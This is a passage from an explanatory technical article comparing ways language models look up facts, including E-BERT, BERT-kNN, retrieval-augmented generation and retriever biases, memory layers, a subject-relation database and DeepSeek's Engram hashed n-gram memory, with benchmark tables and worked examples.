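The lead over BERT grows when questions with helpful names are removed. Part of that growth could be an artefact, because the person name filter deletes questions that BERT's own associations could answer, which puts BERT in particular at a disadvantage. But most of the growth appears once the string match filter is applied, and that filter doesn't depend on BERT.

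The three models still lose between 5 and 7 points from the first column to the last, so names continue to help them, but names can also still mislead them. E-BERT-replace, which received only a vector for the actress Sylvia Lopez, corrected BERT's guess of Spanish to French. E-BERT-concat, which received the same vector and her name, again gave Spanish. This is only one case, but it isolates the effect of a name unusually well because the two inputs differed only in the name.

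E-BERT's lead over the other models was larger when Poerner and colleagues also gave credit for correct answers ranked below first. The entity vectors often move the right answer close to the top but not into first place, perhaps because they are themselves derived from co-occurrence. Wikipedia2Vec learns which words and links go with an article, so its vector for Canada should be close to those for both Ottawa and Toronto. Such vectors can correct a guess about an actor's language that was based on his surname, but there is less reason to expect them to correct "Toronto" as the capital of Canada.

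The method also requires software to identify the subject first. Poerner and colleagues had no vector for the subject of 6% of LAMA's questions and used ordinary BERT for those. They left out most articles with fewer than five links, so the subjects most likely to lack a vector are obscure ones, whose facts models are least likely to know. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhen, Shang and colleagues, 2022) also points out that developers have to retrain the vectors, and sometimes the language model too, whenever the underlying collection of facts changes.

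### Mixing in the nearest neighbours

Retrieval leaves facts in ordinary text and searches the text when a question arrives. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *BERT-kNN*, built such a system from BERT and a copy of English Wikipedia. They hid each word in turn and saved BERT's internal vector for the gap, together with the word that belonged there. A new question then goes through four steps:

1. A keyword search picks the subject's own Wikipedia article or, if there is none, the three most relevant articles.
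2. BERT produces a vector for the gap in the question.
3. The system finds the 128 saved gaps in those articles whose vectors are closest to it, and turns their distances into probabilities for the missing words.
4. It mixes these probabilities with BERT's own.

The keyword search mostly takes care of the subject, and the comparison of gaps takes care of the relation, since a gap after "was born in" resembles other gaps where a birthplace belongs. The mixture is

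P(word) = 0.3 × P(word from neighbours) + 0.7 × P(word from BERT).

For the birthplace of the composer Hans Gefors, BERT gave higher probabilities to Oslo (0.22) and Copenhagen (0.18), which are on topic but false, than to the correct answer, Stockholm, whose probability must have been about 0.09. The retrieved neighbours gave Stockholm a probability of 1.0. With weights of 0.3 for the neighbours and 0.7 for BERT, Stockholm's combined score was about 0.36 (0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.09), while Oslo's fell to 0.15 (0.7 × 0.22).

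The fixed weights limit how much retrieval can correct. In the worked example about Canada, a model without the stored fact gave Toronto 84% and Ottawa 11%. Even if every neighbour's answer were Ottawa, Ottawa would get 38% and Toronto 59%. Retrieval can't overturn a wrong answer that leads the right one by more than 43 percentage points, so the method works best when BERT is unsure.

On LAMA's T-REx and Google-RE questions, BERT alone scored 27.7% and the mixture scored 39.4%. The gain was larger on LAMA-UHN, where the score rose from 20.6% to 34.8%. (The BERT scores differ slightly from those above because Kassner and Schütze used a version that ignores capital letters.) Without the keyword search, the mixture scored 26.9% on LAMA, slightly worse than BERT alone, so finding similar gaps is evidently not enough if they belong to other subjects.

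| Facts | BERT | Neighbours alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 9.8% | 51.1% | 48.6% |
| T-REx | 29.1% | 34.4% | 38.7% |
| SQuAD | 14.1% | 25.5% | 24.9% |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 15.6% | 4.7% | 11.6% |
| From Wikipedia pages created in 2020 | 18.8% | 21.5% | 27.1% |

On common-sense statements, the neighbours made BERT worse. Few Wikipedia articles state that birds can fly, and a keyword search has no obvious article to find. The pages in the last row didn't exist when Google trained BERT, yet BERT alone answered almost a fifth of the questions correctly. Some of the facts may have appeared in older articles, but many of these answers were probably guesses.

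### Why lower perplexity did not give better text

BERT-kNN fills a single gap where a fact belongs, while kNN-LM, a related method from 2020, mixes in neighbours at every word a model writes. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested kNN-LM with GPT-2 small and 117 million saved contexts from Wikipedia. Perplexity on real text improved from 14.8 to 12.6 (lower is better), but the text the model wrote did not get better. Three professional editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the plain model's 51% of the time. Names in kNN-LM's continuations matched those in the original articles no better than names in the plain model's.

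Wang and colleagues found two likely reasons. The neighbours made predictions slightly worse for most words and much better for a few, which improves the average on real text but does little to improve a long passage. The search also became less reliable as the passage grew, because the query was the model's own writing rather than a real article.

This is weak evidence about factual accuracy, since the editors judged fluency, consistency and logic, and agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs. Matching names is also a rough check, because a true continuation can mention different people from the original. But the first explanation fits the common-sense result for BERT-kNN. Many words don't depend on a specific fact, and looking them up adds noise.

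### Reading a retrieved passage

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieved text to the prompt instead of changing the model's output probabilities directly. A retriever, usually a separate neural network, turns the question and each stored passage into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors best match the question's. Assistants that search the web work similarly, although the model often writes the search queries itself and can search again if the first results are poor. Closed-book error rates, such as those from AA-Omniscience, therefore don't apply to a model with search.

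Retrieval can have a large effect when it supplies the right passage. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models simple factual questions, each with a document that contained the answer among unrelated sentences. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 88.0%. Neither model is recent, and because the researchers supplied the documents, these figures exclude errors in the search itself.

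Those errors were the main subject of the study. Fayyaz and colleagues took facts and sentences from Wikipedia, wrote pairs of documents that differed in one respect, and checked which one a retriever scored higher. All the biases they tested for appeared:

- Retrievers preferred a document that used exactly the same form of a name as the question. For "When was Seyhun born?", they favoured a text about "Seyhun" over the same text about "Houshang Seyhoun".
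- They preferred documents that repeated the subject's name.
- They preferred short documents, and documents with the relevant sentence at the start.

Most retrievers scored a document higher if it contained the answer, but this effect was often less consistent than the effects of the irrelevant features.

The researchers then combined several biases in one test. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document included the game's name twice and a statement that it received mixed reviews. The other had a sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, among unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, eight retrievers chose the document with the answer between 0.4% and 8.0% of the time. The best of them, ReasonIR-8B, has 8 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent these errors.

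The test shows that a close match to the words of the question can outweigh the presence of an answer, the same weakness that misprimes and helpful names reveal in language models. Its percentages are not failure rates for ordinary searches, though, because few real pages mix a video game with Nigerian geography. A person choosing between the two documents might also think the first was more on topic. Real systems usually retrieve several passages, so the right one doesn't have to come first.

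With retrieval, the model no longer needs to guess from a surname if the retriever returns a passage that states the fact. But the retriever may return a passage that matches the name and lacks the answer, which leaves the model to guess as before. GPT-4o did about as well with such a document as with none, or slightly worse, partly because it sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information, which is at least better than a false answer.

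A passage that states something false does more harm. Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with a plausible but wrong answer to the document that retrievers ranked highly. Every retriever then ranked it above the document with the right answer in all cases, and the language models' performance was 34% lower than with no document. The resulting on-topic false completion comes from the passage, which users can at least inspect, unlike an association in the model's parameters.

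Matching names exactly also brings back the problem with alternative names that Nishida and colleagues found inside models. A search for "Pepillo II" may miss an article that calls the footballer José García Castro. Searching under several names would help, provided the model or the search software can supply them.

### Memory layers

The remaining designs put a lookup into the model. Berges and colleagues replaced the feed-forward networks in up to three layers with a table of keys and values, both of which are vectors that the model learns during training. At each position, the model compares its current internal vector q with the keys, keeps the few that match best, and adds up their values:

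output = Σ sᵢ × vᵢ,

where vᵢ is a value and sᵢ is a weight that grows with the match between q and key i. The table can hold millions of entries because the model uses only a few at a time.

An ordinary model with 373 million parameters scored 17.7 on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, with partial credit for overlapping words. A version with three memory layers scored 28.1. It had 1.4 billion parameters in total but needed little extra computation. To check that the gain didn't come from size alone, the researchers also trained a mixture-of-experts model, which adds feed-forward networks and uses only some of them for each token. It scored 19.9 with 1.8 billion parameters. A model with 128 billion memory parameters and 1.3 billion other parameters came close to Llama 2 7B on factual questions, though Llama 2 7B was trained with ten times as much computation.

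The lookup key is the model's own internal vector, which already combines the name with its context, so the word "capital" can influence which entries the model finds. But the match is approximate, so two subjects with similar vectors may retrieve some of the same values, as can happen with neighbouring years in an ordinary layer. Berges and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test misleading names, so their results don't show how often this happens.

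### A database of subjects and relations

A database keyed by subject and relation most closely matches how researchers write facts as triples. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small models to use one. They had GPT-4o mark the specific facts in 1,000 documents and trained a smaller model to do the same for a large collection of Wikipedia text, which produced 54.6 million triples.

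LMLMs are language models that learn to query a database before writing a specific fact, using a query such as (Napoleon, birth date). The database returns the value, and the model continues the sentence. The training loss excludes the returned value, so the model is not trained to memorize it.

The table compares models by the share of statements in short biographies that a reference source supports. It also gives the share of T-REx sentences for which the right word was among the first five words the model wrote.

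| Model | Biographies | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM, same size | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| The same LMLM with the database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

On biographies, the database more than doubled accuracy and brought a small model close to one 18 times its size. The gain on T-REx was modest given that the model had access to facts from Wikipedia, the source of T-REx's sentences, and it shrinks to 0.1 points if only the first predicted token counts. The LMLM must often have failed to query the database for the fact, used the wrong terms in its query or received the wrong entry. When Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters four retrieved Wikipedia articles, it scored 75.8% on T-REx, compared with 58.7% for an LMLM of the same size. On biographies, the LMLM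 did better, scoring 23.9% against 20.1%.

The database turns each query into a vector and returns the closest entry if their similarity is at least 0.6, on a scale where identical queries score 1. This lets "date of birth" find "birth date", but it can also return a different fact that is merely similar. If the database has Canada's largest city but not its capital, a query for the capital might match the entry for the largest city closely enough to return "Toronto". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that approximate matching causes errors, though developers can trace them to an entry and correct it. Developers can also make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry.

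### Looking up the last few tokens

DeepSeek's memory module, Engram, uses the simplest key. At every position it looks up one vector for the last two tokens and another for the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalization. Cheng and colleagues could not give every possible sequence its own entry, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs alone. They instead use hashing, a fixed calculation that assigns each sequence to an entry in a table of limited size. Eight such calculations run side by side, so two sequences that share an entry in one table will almost certainly have different entries in the others.

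A gate then decides how much of the retrieved vector to use:

gate = σ(h · k / √d).

Here h is the model's vector for the current context, k is a vector computed from the retrieved memory, d is the number of components in each, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The gate should close if the memory doesn't fit the context. In practice it opened most at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

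Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, 26.7 billion parameters, trained on the same text.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram | With a larger Engram table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

The module improves results on short factual questions only slightly, and on PopQA hardly at all compared with a model of equal size, although its developers describe it as knowledge lookup. It improves reasoning more, which Cheng and colleagues explain by saying that it frees layers the model would otherwise use to work out names and phrases.

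They also switched off the memory in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their former level, while reading comprehension kept 81% to 93%. They conclude that Engram is the main place where the model stores facts. But the model had never run without its memory during training. The memory may also mainly help the model recognize names, in which case removing it would stop the model from finding facts stored in later layers. The gate's higher values at the ends of names and the small gains on TriviaQA and PopQA fit this explanation at least as well as theirs.

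Much larger models have since adopted lookup by recent tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters that also uses four-token keys. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar lookup with a gate. The method is appealing partly because software can determine the keys as soon as it has the text and fetch the entries from cheap memory in advance.

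However, the extra parameters improve prediction less than ordinary ones do. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, added tables for pairs and triples of tokens to small models and trained them on Polish texts from before 1918. With a table about as large as the rest of the model, a 16-million-parameter model predicted text as well as an ordinary one 1.34 times its size. At 349 million parameters, the ratio was 1.16. A 47-million-parameter model whose tables brought it to more than a billion parameters still predicted text less well than an ordinary one with 107 million. Kocur also found that tuning the learning rate separately for each kind of model cut the tables' measured benefit by 34% to 54%, so comparisons without that step may overstate it.

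### Can such a key confuse similar names?

Engram finds entries by hashing tokens, so names aren't confused just because they look alike. In this respect it is more like a database than an ordinary layer is. For example, "in 1641" and "in 1642" lead to different entries, as do "Jordan" and the misspelling "Joordan".

The table can confuse names that end in the same way. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", if each word is one token, the three-token key at the end is "princess of wales". Catherine has had the same title since 2022, so her name and title would produce the same key. Extending the key to four tokens would add only the comma. Two people with identical names would also share an entry, however long the key is. The table can store what these people have in common, but the model needs its other layers to tell them apart.

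The reverse problem is that one fact can have several keys. In "The capital of Canada is", the three-token key at "Canada" is "capital of canada", which contains both the relation and the subject, so the table could in principle store a pointer to Ottawa there. "Canada's capital city is" leads to other entries, which training on the first wording would not fill. An answer that came only from the table would therefore change with the wording, when it should not. A person's pseudonym and real name likewise have separate entries.

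Unrelated phrases can also share an entry by accident. *TF-Engram* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the memory misleads the model because the retrieved value mostly reflects another phrase. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) suggests that sharing may instead help by averaging over phrases with similar meanings. That seems unlikely to be a general explanation, because hashing ignores meaning, so similar phrases are no more likely to share an entry than unrelated ones.

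The gate is the main protection against these mismatches. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), which examines the DeepSeek and Qwen versions, likewise describes it as suppressing memory that disagrees with the context. But a gate can only strengthen or weaken the retrieved vector, so it can't exchange Catherine's entry for Diana's. Engram's first lookup also comes in the second layer, when the model has processed little of the rest of the sentence. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and found that two lookups, one early and one later, worked slightly better than a single early one.

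In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the dependence on tokens by making keys from the model's internal vectors. Lngram splits each vector into groups of four numbers and records only whether each number is positive, so every group becomes one of 16 symbols. It then looks up sequences of two or three symbols. There are only 4,096 possible sequences of three, so each has its own entry instead of sharing one by accident. In models with 2 billion parameters, Lngram averaged 0.62 points higher than Engram across five general tests.

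Different names for the same person could now lead to the same entry if earlier layers have given them similar vectors. But rounding every number to a plus or a minus also discards small differences, which may be all that separates two similar people or two neighbouring years. Zheng and colleagues did not test either effect. A test could give Engram and Lngram the name pairs from RedirectQA and pairs of different people whose names end alike, then check which entries each model retrieves.
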